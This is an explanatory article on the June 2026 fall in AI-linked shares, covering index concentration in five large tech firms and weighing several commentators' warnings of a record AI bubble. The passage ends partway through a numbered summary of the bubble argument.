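# Tech concentration and the June 2026 warnings of a record AI bust

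## The June 2026 sell-off and the terms of the debate

In June 2026, after a long climb, the shares of companies that build, supply or pay for artificial intelligence (AI) fell sharply on several days in New York and Seoul. The falls revived an argument about whether AI shares were a bubble. Some academics and investors warned that a bust could do more damage than any previous crash, while others expected the shares to resume rising after a pause.

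A bubble is a rise in prices well beyond what the assets' expected future earnings can justify, and it lasts only while buyers hope to resell at a higher price. A correction is a fall, often of 10% or more from a peak, that interrupts a longer rise without ending it. In its first weeks, a correction looks like a bursting bubble on a price chart. The difference depends on companies' future earnings, so people could watch the same trading days in June and disagree about what they had seen.

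A company's market capitalisation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. An index combines the prices of many shares into a single number. The S&P 500 covers 500 large American companies, the Nasdaq Composite is heavy with technology firms, and the KOSPI is South Korea's main share index.

Much of the worry concerned the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, chiefly Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. These four planned up to $720 billion of capital spending in 2026, on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, according to Associated Press' *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026). Alphabet alone planned as much as $190 billion, more than the market capitalisation of Disney. The hyperscalers at first paid from cash on hand, but by June they were also raising money from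 investors. Amazon had sold $54 billion of bonds in March, and Alphabet said in early June that it was raising $80 billion by selling new shares.

### Early June

On Friday 5 June, the US Labor Department reported that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, about twice what forecasters expected. Strong hiring can feed inflation, so investors came to expect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates by the end of the year. Troise and Veiga (2026) described surging bond yields and the worst day for US shares since October in *Stock market slump*. The S&P 500 fell 2.64% and the Nasdaq fell 4.18%, the Nasdaq's worst day since April 2025, according to The News International's *Nasdaq posts biggest drop since 2025 as investors dump AI stocks* (2026).

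Broadcom, a large chipmaker, had recently given investors a weak outlook for its business, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999'*, counts as a second trigger alongside the jobs report. The jobs figures changed what investors expected of interest rates, while Broadcom's outlook bore directly on how much the chip companies would earn.

The fall also ended nine straight weeks of gains for the S&P 500, and some strategists thought the streak was enough to explain it. *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026), in The Straits Times, quotes Ohsung Kwon of the bank Wells Fargo, who called chip shares "way overbought" but did not expect their long rise to end there. The opposite view, that the market was in a bubble, was in print before prices fell. Owen Lamont, a fund manager at Acadian Asset Management, had argued on 3 June that forecasts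 of company earnings were too optimistic. Lichtenberg names Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan and Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, among those who had voiced unease in the preceding days and weeks.

The sell-off reached Seoul on Monday 8 June, when the KOSPI fell 8.29% to close at 7,484.41. Jun (2026), in *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle*, reported fears that chipmakers' profits would soon stop rising and that interest rates would go up. The index then gained about 22% in two weeks, closing near 9,115 on 22 June. An investor who bought the index at the 8 June close was therefore still almost 10% ahead after the much better-known fall of 23 June.

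### The week of 22 June

On Monday 22 June the sell-off hit the companies that pay for data centres. Reuters reported in *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) that by midday in New York Alphabet was down 6%, on course to lose more than $256 billion of market capitalisation in a day. Amazon was down 4.8%, and Meta and Microsoft had each lost around 3%. The Associated Press later put the day's fall in both Amazon and Alphabet at about 5%. Alphabet also had bad news of its own, as the Nobel laureate John Jumper had just said he was leaving its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, for the rival company Anthropic, but the other three companies fell without any such news.

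Most chip shares rose that Monday. Micron, which makes memory chips, gained 5.8% and reached a record. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told Reuters that the market was separating the companies that receive the checks from "those who are writing the checks".

On Tuesday 23 June, South Korea's KOSPI fell 910.71 points, or 9.99%, to close at 8,203.84, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop nearly 10 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026). The one-day fall was just short of the 10% that usually defines a correction. Samsung Electronics lost 12.31% and the memory-chip maker SK hynix 12.47%. Once the index had been down more than 8% for a minute, the exchange's circuit breaker stopped trading for 20 minutes. In New York later that day, Nvidia, Micron, Broadcom and Lam Research, all suppliers to the data-centre boom, led the market down.

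*KOSPI Plunges 10% Amid Tech Sell-Off* (IANS, 2026) reports that foreign investors in Seoul sold 4.13 trillion won more in shares than they bought, about $2.7 billion at that day's exchange rate. The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, partly blames small investors who had borrowed to buy shares and had to sell when prices dropped, and funds that use borrowing to multiply the daily moves of chip shares. Forced sales can deepen a fall, but Xinhua reports that small investors as a group bought more than they sold that day, looking for bargains while foreigners and institutions sold. The KOSPI then recovered some ground before dropping another 5.81% on Friday 26 June (Jun, *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips*, 2026).

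SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had the week's most discussed share-price fall. Its shares had risen sharply after it went public earlier in the month. They then fell for three sessions in a row, through Monday 22 June, losing more than $600 billion in market value, according to The Irish Times' *SpaceX stock declines for third day* (2026). That Monday, the company launched its first bond sale, seeking to raise up to $25 billion. Holloway (2026) reports in *SpaceX Bond Issue Triggers Global Tech Sell-Off* that the shares were down 16% on the day, at $154.

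The headline on that last article gives the bond sale more weight than the dates allow. Two of the three losing sessions came before the launch, so the bonds can explain only the third, unless news of the sale got out early. Lenders were keen to buy. Stanciuc (2026), in *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*, reported orders of roughly $89 billion and said the proceeds would mostly repay a $20 billion short-term loan, which had itself replaced costlier debt from Musk's companies X and xAI. The sale therefore mostly replaced existing debt rather than adding to it. This doesn't prove the shareholders wrong, because a lender needs SpaceX only to pay its debts, while anyone who bought shares at the mid-June price needed it to grow enormously.

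Oracle, which sells software and rents out computing power, had the worst week of the large technology companies in the news. Its shares lost 19% in five days, its heaviest weekly loss since the dot-com crash of the early 2000s. *The worst week in 25 years*, an analysis in the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026), put the shares about 55% below their peak. The same analysis describes record demand for Oracle's AI infrastructure, an order backlog worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a majority of analysts who still recommended the shares. Investors feared what it would cost Oracle to meet the demand.

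### How the reported causes lower a share price

A share is a claim on a company's future earnings. Its price depends on how much investors expect the company to earn and how much they will pay today for a dollar of future earnings.

Interest rates act on the price of that later dollar. If an investor can earn a yearly rate *r* elsewhere, then a payment *C* that arrives in *n* years is worth

present value = *C* / (1 + *r*)ⁿ

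Suppose a company will earn $100 one year from now and another $100 twenty years from now. At a rate of 4%, the near payment is worth $96.15 today and the distant one $45.64. At 5%, they are worth $95.24 and $37.69. The near payment loses about 1% of its value and the distant one about 17%, because the higher rate compounds over twenty years instead of one. A company that spends heavily on data centres now, in the hope of large earnings in the 2030s and 2040s, resembles the distant payment, while an electricity utility with steady profits this year is closer to the near one.

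This mechanism fits 5 June well, when bond yields jumped and technology fell harder than the rest of the market, but it fits the later falls less well. WPLG's *Sharp drops in Big Tech companies pull stocks lower on Wall Street* (2026) attributed the American losses of 23 June to worry about higher rates by the end of the year. But in the example above, a quarter-percentage-point rise lasting the full twenty years would take less than 5% off the distant payment, and SK hynix lost more than twice that in a day. Fear of higher rates should also have hurt both Micron and Alphabet on 22 June, yet Micron hit a record high while Alphabet sank.

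Doubts about the return on AI spending lower expected earnings. If a data centre brings in less than it cost, its owner's shareholders bear the loss, so the share price falls as soon as investors think this likely. A company that sells new shares to pay for construction also divides its future earnings among more shareholders. This explanation fits 22 June, when shares in companies that buy chips fell and shares in chipmakers rose. It can also explain the next day if investors had begun to suspect that hyperscalers would have to cut their capital spending, which is revenue for chipmakers and so affects their expected earnings too. Xinhua listed concern over the cost of AI infrastructure in the United States among the causes of the fall in Seoul.

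Jun (2026), in *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%*, attributed the fall to profit-taking rather than to the state of the economy. Profit-taking requires no new opinion about the company. Holders sell to lock in large gains, and the price drops until enough buyers come forward. Samsung and SK hynix shareholders had such gains, since the two shares were up 175% and 331% before 23 June, according to The Peak. But this explanation is almost impossible to refute, because anyone who sells after a long rise takes a profit, whatever the motive. It also does not explain why so many people sold on the same Tuesday.

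### The warnings of 26 June

By then the worry had spread beyond professional investors. On 25 June, *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble* (Wilkins, 2026) reported the results of a poll by Haystack News, a news platform, on how concerned people were about an AI bubble. Of more than 4,100 respondents, 55% were "very concerned", 14.5% "somewhat concerned" and 9.4% "not very concerned", while about a fifth gave some other answer. A news platform's poll tends to reach people who follow the news closely, and in June the news was full of falling shares. The result is therefore weak evidence that 55% of all Americans were very worried, though it is decent evidence that the idea of an AI bubble had become familiar to the public.

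The next day the French news agency AFP published *Should we fear an AI bubble bust?* (2026), which newspapers in several countries, including Hürriyet Daily News, reprinted. Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told AFP that there were "many indications that we are in a bubble" and that a blow to the biggest companies would affect everyone. The five largest, all technology firms, were together worth about $18 trillion. AFP cited "some experts" for the stronger claim that the damage could be greater than anything Wall Street had ever seen.

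The report also included less gloomy views. Brent Fredberg, director of investments at Brandes Investment Partners, was uneasy about technology companies investing in AI start-ups that then buy the investors' products, but he considered the companies' debts still fairly modest and saw less wild speculation than in the late 1990s. Christian Stocker of the bank UniCredit called the falls "not a fundamental break" and attributed them to profit-taking, higher rates and a test of how much investors would pay.

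## How much of the market five companies made up

The five companies behind AFP's $18 trillion were Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, though AFP did not name them. The same five lead a mid-year ranking by market value from the consultancy EY, reported in trend.at's *US-Techfirmen bauen Dominanz bei Börsenbewertungen aus* (2026). Nvidia was first at $4.85 trillion, and the newly listed SpaceX was sixth at $2.25 trillion.

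The table measures company size in two ways. Market capitalisation counts all of a company's shares. The value of its tradable shares is usually lower because index compilers leave out shares that founders and other long-term holders are unlikely to sell. The market capitalisations come from TipRanks' *ACWI Holdings Information* (2026), and the values of tradable shares come from the index compiler MSCI (2026). A company's weight is its share of the index's total value. The June weights are those of State Street's (2026) fund that copies the S&P 500, and the October weights come from a later State Street page (2026).

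| Company | Market capitalisation, about 18 June | Tradable shares, 30 June | Weight in S&P 500, 30 June | Weight in S&P 500, 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $5.10tn | $4.62tn | 7.57% | 7.59% |
| Apple | $4.38tn | $4.25tn | 6.64% | 7.71% |
| Alphabet | about $4.3tn | about $3.7tn | 5.88% | 4.55% |
| Microsoft | $2.82tn | $2.63tn | 4.33% | 5.94% |
| Amazon | $2.63tn | $2.31tn | 3.65% | 3.61% |
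| Together | about $19.2tn | about $17.5tn | 28.1% | 29.4% |

Both dollar figures for Alphabet are estimates. Reuters reported that a 6% fall on 22 June was taking $256 billion off the company's market value, which implies a value of about $4.3 trillion before the fall. MSCI lists one of Alphabet's two traded share classes at $2.08 trillion, and the other has about four-fifths of that class's weight in the index. The total was about $19 trillion in mid-June, and a week of falls followed, so AFP's $18 trillion is a fair round number.

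### Shares of the American and world markets

The June sell-off did not start a decline in concentration, the share of an index's value in its few largest companies. The five companies made up 28.1% of the S&P 500 at the end of June and 30.0% a month later, based on the holdings of the fund company Vanguard (2026). At the end of October, their share was 29.4%. Over those four months, Microsoft's weight grew by more than a third, while Alphabet's shrank by more than a fifth.

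The ten largest companies made up about 38% of the index in June and close to 39% in October. State Street's June list of the ten largest holdings adds up to only 36.7% because two of the ten are Alphabet shares. The tenth company was the drugmaker Eli Lilly, at 1.47% in Equibles' *SPY · Spdr S&P 500 ETF Trust ETF* (2026), which lists another S&P 500 fund's holdings from a regulatory filing. Greenberg (2026), in *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?*, put the top ten at a record 43% in mid-July, but on the June weights, reaching 43% takes fourteen companies.

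The five companies made up a smaller share of the world's stock market than of the S&P 500. In mid-June, Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon made up 13.9% of a fund that tracks the MSCI ACWI, an index of large and mid-sized companies in rich and emerging economies. If Alphabet's weight relative to the other four was the same as in the S&P 500, the five together made up between 17% and 18% of the fund. At the end of September, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft made up 12.0% of a broader MSCI index, which covers 8,036 companies worth $114.8 trillion (MSCI, 2026).

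The American stock market is not especially concentrated by international standards. *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026) cites a comparison by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan in which only Japan and India have a smaller share of market value in their ten largest companies than the United States. In South Korea, the ten largest companies make up around 80% of the market, and two of them make up almost half.

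### The comparison with China

AFP's report, as printed in Hürriyet Daily News, called the $18 trillion "almost the size of China's entire economy". The two figures are close, as China's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces in a year, was between $19 trillion and $20 trillion in 2025. But a market capitalisation is the price of owning a company and all its future earnings, while GDP is one year's output. Comparing them is like comparing the price of one family's house with another family's salary, so it gives only a sense of scale.

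Comparing American share values with American GDP is more useful. Nvidia's tradable shares were worth $4.62 trillion and made up 7.57% of the S&P 500, so the index was worth about $61 trillion. The same calculation with Apple's figures gives $64 trillion, because MSCI and the S&P 500's compiler count tradable shares slightly differently. US GDP is roughly $32 trillion a year, so the index was worth about two years of GDP, and the five companies were worth a little over half a year.

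This ratio divides a price by a yearly flow, like the price of a house divided by its owner's income. It is meaningful because both numbers belong to the same economy and the ratio can be tracked over time. *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2026), from SIFMA, the trade association of American brokers and investment banks, reports that the S&P 500 rose 20.9% in the year to June. That is several times the usual growth in the dollar value of US output, so the ratio rose steeply. It is a rough gauge, since the largest American companies earn much of their money abroad.

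### What the weights do to the index

An index's return is the sum of each company's weight multiplied by its return:

index return = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Suppose the five companies fall 40% from their June weights and every other share stays where it is. The index then changes by

0.281 × (−40%) = −11.2%

Shareholders in the five companies would lose about $7 trillion, but the index would fall by no more than in an ordinary correction. If all five became worthless, the index would lose 28%. Concentration in five companies therefore cannot by itself cause a record crash in the index, because the shares of many other companies would have to fall as well.

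AI companies extend well beyond these five. SIFMA puts the technology sector at 38.0% of the S&P 500 at the end of June. That figure excludes Alphabet and Meta, which index compilers classify as communication services, and Amazon, which they classify as a consumer company. Including those three raises the share to 49.5%. If that whole group fell 40%, the index would lose about 20% even if every other stock held steady.

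In June, the largest companies fell while the rest of the market rose. S&P's *Index Dashboard* (2026) shows that the 50 largest companies fell 4.62% for the month and the S&P 500 fell only 0.95%. A version of the index that weights all 500 companies equally gained 2.38%. Investors were moving money from some American shares to others. In a general panic, they would sell most shares at once, and the smaller companies would offer much less protection.

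A second measure converts unequal weights into a number of companies:

effective number = 1 / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²)

The effective number of companies in an index is 1 divided by the sum of their squared weights. It is 500 for 500 companies of equal size, and close to 1 if one company makes up nearly the whole index. With the June weights in Equibles' list, and Alphabet's two share classes counted together, the squares add up to about 0.021 and the effective number is about 47. The S&P 500 was therefore as concentrated as an equal investment in 47 companies. The five companies account for almost four-fifths of the sum because squaring gives large weights much more influence than small ones. Buying shares from the whole world only partly reduces the concentration. Trackinsight's *iShares MSCI ACWI ETF* (2026) gives a world fund with 2,189 holdings an "effective diversification" of 111.

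### Earlier peaks

Edwards and Didio (2026), in *In the Shadows of Giants*, follow the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 every quarter from June 1965 to June 2025. They work for S&P Dow Jones Indices, which compiles the index, so their series uses one method throughout. Their company weights for 1965 and the changes they report for each decade give these levels:

| June of | Top ten's share of the S&P 500 | Index's yearly price return over the next ten years |
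|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 38.2% | 1.2% |
| 1975 | 29.1% | 10.8% |
| 1985 | 19.5% | 12.5% |
| 1995 | 17.7% | 10.0% |
| 2005 | 20.9% | 5.5% |
| 2015 | 17.8% | 11.7% |
| 2025 | 38.2% | – |

People who worry about concentration usually look back to the early 1970s, when investors paid high prices for a few dozen admired large companies, or to March 2000, the peak of the dot-com boom. In this series, the top ten companies had a smaller share of the index both times than in 2025. Edwards and Didio say their share had not been that high since the mid-1960s. The technology sector's share of the index was also "well above" the levels of the dot-com peak, according to The Business Times' *US tech stocks' market dominance presents new risks* (3 June 2026).

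The closest precedent is 1965, when AT&T, General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey (now Exxon), IBM and Du Pont made up 27.5% of the S&P 500, compared with 28.1% for the five largest companies in June 2026. AT&T alone was 9.1% of the index, a larger share than Nvidia or Apple had in 2026. A warning that the market had never been so concentrated would be true of the past fifty years or so, but it would overlook the similar concentration in 1965.

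### Whether concentration predicts poor returns

The table gives little evidence that high concentration leads to low returns. Across the six decades, the correlation between the top ten's share at the start and the return over the following ten years is about −0.7, but without the decade that began in June 1965 it is about zero. American shares had a price return of barely 1% a year in that decade, which also included an oil shock and high inflation that would have hurt shares whatever the size of the largest companies.

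Edwards and Didio trace the ten largest companies of 1965 through sixty years of mergers and break-ups. They find that three went through bankruptcy proceedings and that all ended with much smaller weights in the index, with the average falling from 3.8% to 0.24%. Yet the index returned 7.4% a year before dividends, because other companies took their place. None of the ten largest companies of June 2025 was in the index in 1965, and by the paper's rough estimate those ten account for about a third of the index's growth since. This is good evidence that an investor with sixty years to wait can survive the decline of the largest companies, but it is little comfort to someone who retired in 1975. The paper's publisher also earns fees from funds that copy its indexes, so it has an interest in the conclusion that owning the whole index works well.

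Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan of Morgan Stanley found that the S&P 500 had above-average returns while concentration was rising and below-average returns while it was falling. Edwards and Didio find a mildly positive correlation of the same kind, strongest in the late 1990s and early 2020s. Carlson, a money manager who has written about worries over concentration since 2018, cites the Morgan Stanley work as a reason for calm, since concentration accompanies rising markets.

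The index's tendency to rise along with concentration is a weak reason not to worry about concentration. When the largest companies do very well, their gains almost automatically raise both the index and their share of it. An investor could profit from the pattern only by knowing in advance whether concentration would rise or fall. The pattern also held throughout the late 1990s, until the bust.

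### Matching profits

A company's large weight in the index is less worrying if it also earns a large share of the profits. Carlson cites a JPMorgan chart in which the ten largest companies make up almost 40% of the S&P 500's value and almost 40% of its earnings, and concludes that the weights "make sense relative to the fundamentals". The chart covers ten companies, but if the match also holds for the five, they earn about 28% of the index's profits, though each company's share of profits could still differ a good deal from its share of value.

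Profits were also growing quickly. On 30 June, analysts expected the S&P 500's second-quarter earnings to be 23.2% higher than a year before. By 24 July, when 27% of companies had reported, the figure was 37.9%, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). Earnings were therefore rising faster than share prices had over the previous year.

If the ten largest companies' share of profits matches their share of the index, investors are not paying much more for a dollar of their earnings than for a dollar of everyone else's. But this does not show that the earnings will last, especially since the five companies are closely tied. When Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia, Nvidia records the revenue at once, while Microsoft spreads the cost over several years through depreciation, a yearly charge for the ageing of its equipment. While spending is growing, their combined profit is therefore higher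 than it will be once spending levels off and depreciation catches up, so the building boom itself accounts for part of the largest companies' high share of earnings.

### Savers who never chose the five

An index fund holds every company in an index in proportion to its weight. A saver who put $1,000 into an S&P 500 fund at the end of June bought about $76 of Nvidia, $66 of Apple, $59 of Alphabet, $43 of Microsoft and $37 of Amazon. In total, about $281 went into five companies that the saver had not individually chosen.

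Edwards and Didio note that companies' weights in the index rise and fall with their share prices, so a fund that tracks it does not need to trade to keep up. Someone who bought an S&P 500 fund in June 2015 had 17.8% of that investment in the ten largest companies, and eleven years later the figure had risen to about 38% without the investor doing anything. At the end of July, Vanguard's S&P 500 fund alone held $506 billion of shares in the five companies, and a 40% fall in those shares would have cost its investors about $200 billion.

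An index's rules also determine which companies savers own. To enter the S&P 500, a company must have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. SpaceX lost $4.94 billion in 2025 and $4.28 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it stayed out. SIFMA reports that SpaceX was given fast-track entry to the Nasdaq 100 and the Russell 1000. Two savers could therefore both think they had bought "the American market" when only one of their funds held SpaceX, the world's sixth most valuable company.

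Savers can avoid much of this concentration with a fund that holds all 500 companies in equal amounts, but they may earn less. The equal-weight version of the index did better than the ordinary S&P 500 in June, but over the whole second quarter it returned 11.4%, almost four percentage points less than the ordinary index's 15.2%.

### Five companies and one bet

Owning several companies reduces risk because their bad days do not all coincide. A simple formula shows how much. Suppose every share has the same volatility *σ*, a measure of how widely its return varies, and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if two shares move independently and 1 if they always move together. For an effective number of companies *N*,

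volatility of the whole = *σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

If each stock has a volatility of 30% and each pair has a correlation of 0.3, an index of 500 equal companies has a volatility of 16.5%. The S&P 500 is as concentrated as an index of 47 equal companies, which raises the volatility to 16.8%. Raising the correlation to 0.5 as well brings it to 21.4%. On these assumptions, companies that depend on the same thing add much more risk to an index than the size of its largest companies does on its own. Five equal companies with a correlation of 0.6 spread risk only about as well as one and a half independent ones.

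How much this concentration matters depends largely on how closely the five companies are tied together. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are hyperscalers and Nvidia supplies them, so these four, unlike Apple, would suffer if AI services earned too little. The hyperscalers' shares fell together on 22 June, as one would expect of companies that have all invested in AI services.

Over a longer period, the five companies' shares look more independent. In the year to mid-June, Apple gained 52% and Nvidia 45%, while Amazon gained 15% and Microsoft lost 21%, according to TipRanks. Traders also didn't expect larger swings in the index as a whole. The VIX, which measures the volatility implied by S&P 500 option prices, averaged 18.0% in June, slightly less than a year earlier. The group is also partly hedged, because if the hyperscalers cut their spending, Nvidia's sales fall but the hyperscalers'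 cash flow improves.

These figures come from a boom, however, when investors mostly disagreed about which companies would gain most from AI. If they came to doubt that AI would be profitable at all, four of the five would probably fall together. The largest companies of 1965 had less in common. A slump in car sales would have hurt General Motors and, by reducing demand for petrol, Standard Oil, but it would have had little effect on demand for AT&T's telephone service.

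## The case that AI is a bubble whose bursting would set records

Even if AI shares are badly overpriced, their fall might not be the worst in history. Those who warned of a bubble in and around June 2026 mostly argued that the shares were overpriced, and only some ranked the danger against earlier crashes.

### Goldstein's warning

Itay Goldstein, the Wharton professor in AFP's report, made a cautious version of the case. Goldstein thought it "likely that there is overpricing" and expected that a blow to the largest companies would spread, but did not say when a crash might come, how far prices might fall, or whether the damage would set a record.

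"The numbers back him up," AFP added, citing the $18 trillion, but that figure measures the five companies' size, and an enormous company can be fairly priced. The article does not list the indications Goldstein relied on, so readers have to take his judgment largely on trust. His research on bank runs and financial crises is some reason to trust it, but it is not a track record of market forecasts.

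### Grantham's claim

Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the Boston investment firm GMO, went much further on 25 June on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. Kim (2026), in *Billionaire who called dot-com crash warns of 'major collapse'*, quotes Grantham as calling the AI market "the biggest bubble in history", but the article ends by ranking it third. The podcast's description, The Diary Of CEO's *Billionaire's WARNING* (2026), calls it "the biggest in American history". Fortune (2026) reports that the host later put that wording to Ray Dalio, who replied "He's right". The American wording is therefore better supported, and it leaves open whether Japan's boom of the late 1980s was bigger.

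Grantham expected a collapse "certainly within a few years" and possibly within days. Others who thought the boom was nearly over expected one more surge first. Fortune's *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (2026), published the day after the podcast, described a "blow-off phase" before the bubble pops.

The reasoning is clearest in an essay from January. Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, defines a bubble as a price at least two standard deviations above its long-term trend, after inflation:

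(price − trend price) / *σ* ≥ 2

Here *σ*, the standard deviation, measures how far the price usually strays from the trend. If those gaps followed a bell curve, a price would be this high only about 2% of the time. GMO studied more than 300 such episodes. A few, such as the rise in oil prices after 1970, proved lasting, but in large developed stock markets prices had always fallen back to the old trend, as American shares did after 1929, 1972 and 2000.

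This definition compares a price with its own past, whereas the usual one compares it with future earnings. If AI permanently raised profit growth, share prices could stay far above the old trend without being too high. Grantham answers that great inventions, from railways to the internet, have repeatedly led to over-investment and then a crash. He thinks AI may be as important as the railways were, and sees this as a reason to worry, because better ideas attract more money. Amazon's shares fell 92% after the dot-com boom, though the company later became one of the five largest in the country.

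Grantham also argues that investors tend to pay the most for each dollar of profit when profits are unusually high. American shares cost 7.5 times yearly earnings in December 1974, during a deep recession, and 35 times in March 2000, when earnings were at a record. If a company earns $10 a share and investors pay 30 times earnings, each share costs $300. If earnings then fall 20% to $8 and investors will pay only 20 times earnings, the share price falls 47% to $160.

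Another argument is that AI has pushed the largest companies into competition with one another. For years each dominated its own business, such as search or online retail, and earned near-monopoly profits. Now they are spending heavily to sell similar AI products. *'Blood in the streets'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Grantham calling this a "brutal, competitive world", and Thal Larsen's *A stock market veteran's view on the AI bubble* summarises his view as "a fight to the death". This is the strongest part of Grantham's case because it does not depend on AI disappointing its users. Even if AI is enormously useful, competition could push down its price and leave the owners of the data centres with little profit.

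On the podcast, Grantham also saw "signs of manic euphoria", above all in SpaceX, which had defined its target market as a quarter of global GDP. He expected people to remember SpaceX's business plan the way they remember the South Sea Bubble, a British share mania of 1720.

The claim that AI is the biggest bubble ever is harder to defend than the claim that it is a bubble. Edward Chancellor, a financial historian who wrote the second half of the January essay, divides the price of American shares by their average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years. This ratio has averaged 17.6 since 1880. It peaked at 32.6 in 1929, 43.5 in 2000 and 38.6 in 2021. Chancellor calls the 2000 figure "a record unsurpassed to this day", so by this measure American shares were still cheaper in January 2026 than at the height of the dot-com boom. Prices rose steeply in the second quarter, which probably narrowed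 the gap. An AI bubble could still be the biggest in dollars, but dollar records are easy to set in a growing economy. At June's prices, an ordinary 10% correction in the S&P 500 would erase about $6 trillion.

### Grantham's record and interests

GMO, as Thal Larsen notes, made its name by betting against the technology mania of the late 1990s and the housing boom of the mid-2000s, both of which ended in crashes.

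Grantham's next big call, that American shares were in a bubble, was only half right. The bubble he identified peaked in December 2021, and in 2022 the S&P 500 fell 25% and the big technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven lost almost half their value. But prices did not return to their old trend, as Grantham concedes they had after every earlier bubble of this kind. By the end of June 2026 the S&P 500 was more than 50% above its 2021 peak, so an investor who sold at that peak and stayed out missed a large gain.

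Grantham blames ChatGPT, saying it revived a market that was still deflating. In an April interview with Fortune (2026), Grantham called the result a "bubble within a bubble". The dates do not fit this account very well, because the S&P 500 reached its low in October 2022 and had already risen more than 10% before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Excitement about AI may have prolonged the recovery, but something else began it. The explanation also treats a missed forecast as a postponed one, which would make the forecast impossible to disprove if Grantham could keep postponing the crash.

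Grantham had a commercial interest in the June warnings. GMO manages about $84 billion, and a firm with its reputation gains when investors worry about high prices. Grantham had also just published a memoir, *The Making of a Permabear*, with Chancellor's help. On the podcast, Grantham advised holding bonds, cash and a little gold and silver, and buying shares in countries such as Japan, Canada and Australia. Grantham expressed the same view in *Almost Everything Looks More Attractive Than the US Equity Market*, an interview published by the investment research firm Morningstar.

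### Gambles's earlier warnings

Paul Gambles, managing partner of the Bangkok financial firm MBMG Group, has called AI a bubble since at least February 2024, when he told CNBC that "we are deeply into bubble territory". In September 2024 he wrote that AI shares "will exacerbate and may even trigger any crash". Both remarks appear in an appendix to a 2025 MBMG essay, which an AI system wrote at his request. Neither the remarks nor the essay ranks AI against earlier bubbles.

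The essay's case against the excitement is mostly about the technology. Gambles argues that large language models recognise patterns without understanding them, that their training data is getting worse as it multiplies, and that new technologies usually take decades to change economies. Whether a model understands anything matters little to shareholders if customers pay for its work. The September 2024 note has a better argument, because investors can be right about a technology and still overpay for the shares. It argues that the internet did transform the world, but that the overhyped companies of 1999 were not the ones that did it.

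Gambles was less worried earlier. In July 2023 MBMG saw no "AI bubble fit to burst" and expected AI shares, other technology shares and the rest of the market to weaken together eventually, from shared causes. That was good advice at the time, since AI shares kept rising. The February 2024 warning came much too early for anyone who acted on it. Nvidia's shares then cost about $70, adjusted for a later share split, and in late June 2026 they cost about $194, according to the Miami Herald's *Wall Street veteran warns of epic stock market crash*. MBMG's advisory arm sells investment advice under a Thai licence, so its warnings also advertise its services.

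### Garran's multiple of seventeen

In October 2025, Julien Garran of the MacroStrategy Partnership, a research firm, told clients that the AI bubble was 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble and four times the size of the housing bubble before 2008. Several journalists spread the claim, including Harvey (2025) in *One Analyst Says AI Is the Biggest Bubble in History*.

Garran started from an idea of the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who held that an economy has a natural interest rate at which saving and investment balance. When borrowing costs less than that, projects that should never have gone ahead look profitable, and money and work flow into them. Garran used the gap between the two rates to estimate how much the economy had misdirected, as a share of GDP. PC Gamer's *Fabulous news everyone* gives the results as about 18% before the 2008 crash and 65% in 2025. Dividing one by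 the other gives

65 / 18 = 3.6

which rounds to four. A multiple of 17 implies that the dot-com figure was about 3.8% of GDP, since 65 / 17 = 3.8.

The method does not support a claim about AI. The 65% also covers property, venture capital and NFTs, the digital collectibles that boomed in 2021. The four hyperscalers plan capital spending of $720 billion for 2026, a little over 2% of American GDP. Ten years at that rate would come to about a third of Garran's figure, even if all of it were wasted. The multiple also depends heavily on the estimate for 2000. If misdirected money that year came to 6% of GDP instead of 3.8%, the multiple would drop from 17 to 11. The whole calculation also rests on an estimate of the natural rate of interest, which nobody can observe.

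As evidence about AI itself, Garran cited a study in which AI completed between 1.5% and 34% of the tasks at a software company, and observed that heavy users cost AI companies more in computing power than they paid in subscriptions. The task figures are out of date because models improved a great deal over the following year. But better models do not eliminate the losses on heavy users unless customers also pay more or computing gets cheaper.

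Garran led the commodities strategy team at the bank UBS before joining the firm. PC Gamer notes that the firm has long been sceptical of AI and advises clients to invest little or nothing in it. Anyone who followed that advice in October 2025 missed the climb that lasted until June.

### The shared argument, step by step

These commentators rely on different evidence, and none of them makes the whole argument for a record bust. The argument below combines their points.

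1. AI share prices exceed any earnings the companies can plausibly reach. This is a judgment. Analysts can measure prices against past profits, and on that measure American shares are expensive, but the claim is about profits that do not exist yet.

2. Much of the excess lies in the largest companies. Their weight is a measurement, at 28% of the S&P 500 for the top five in June. That they are the overpriced ones is a judgment, and the ten largest companies' matching share of profits counts against it. Grantham's point about competition is the best reply, since it gives a reason to expect those profits to shrink.

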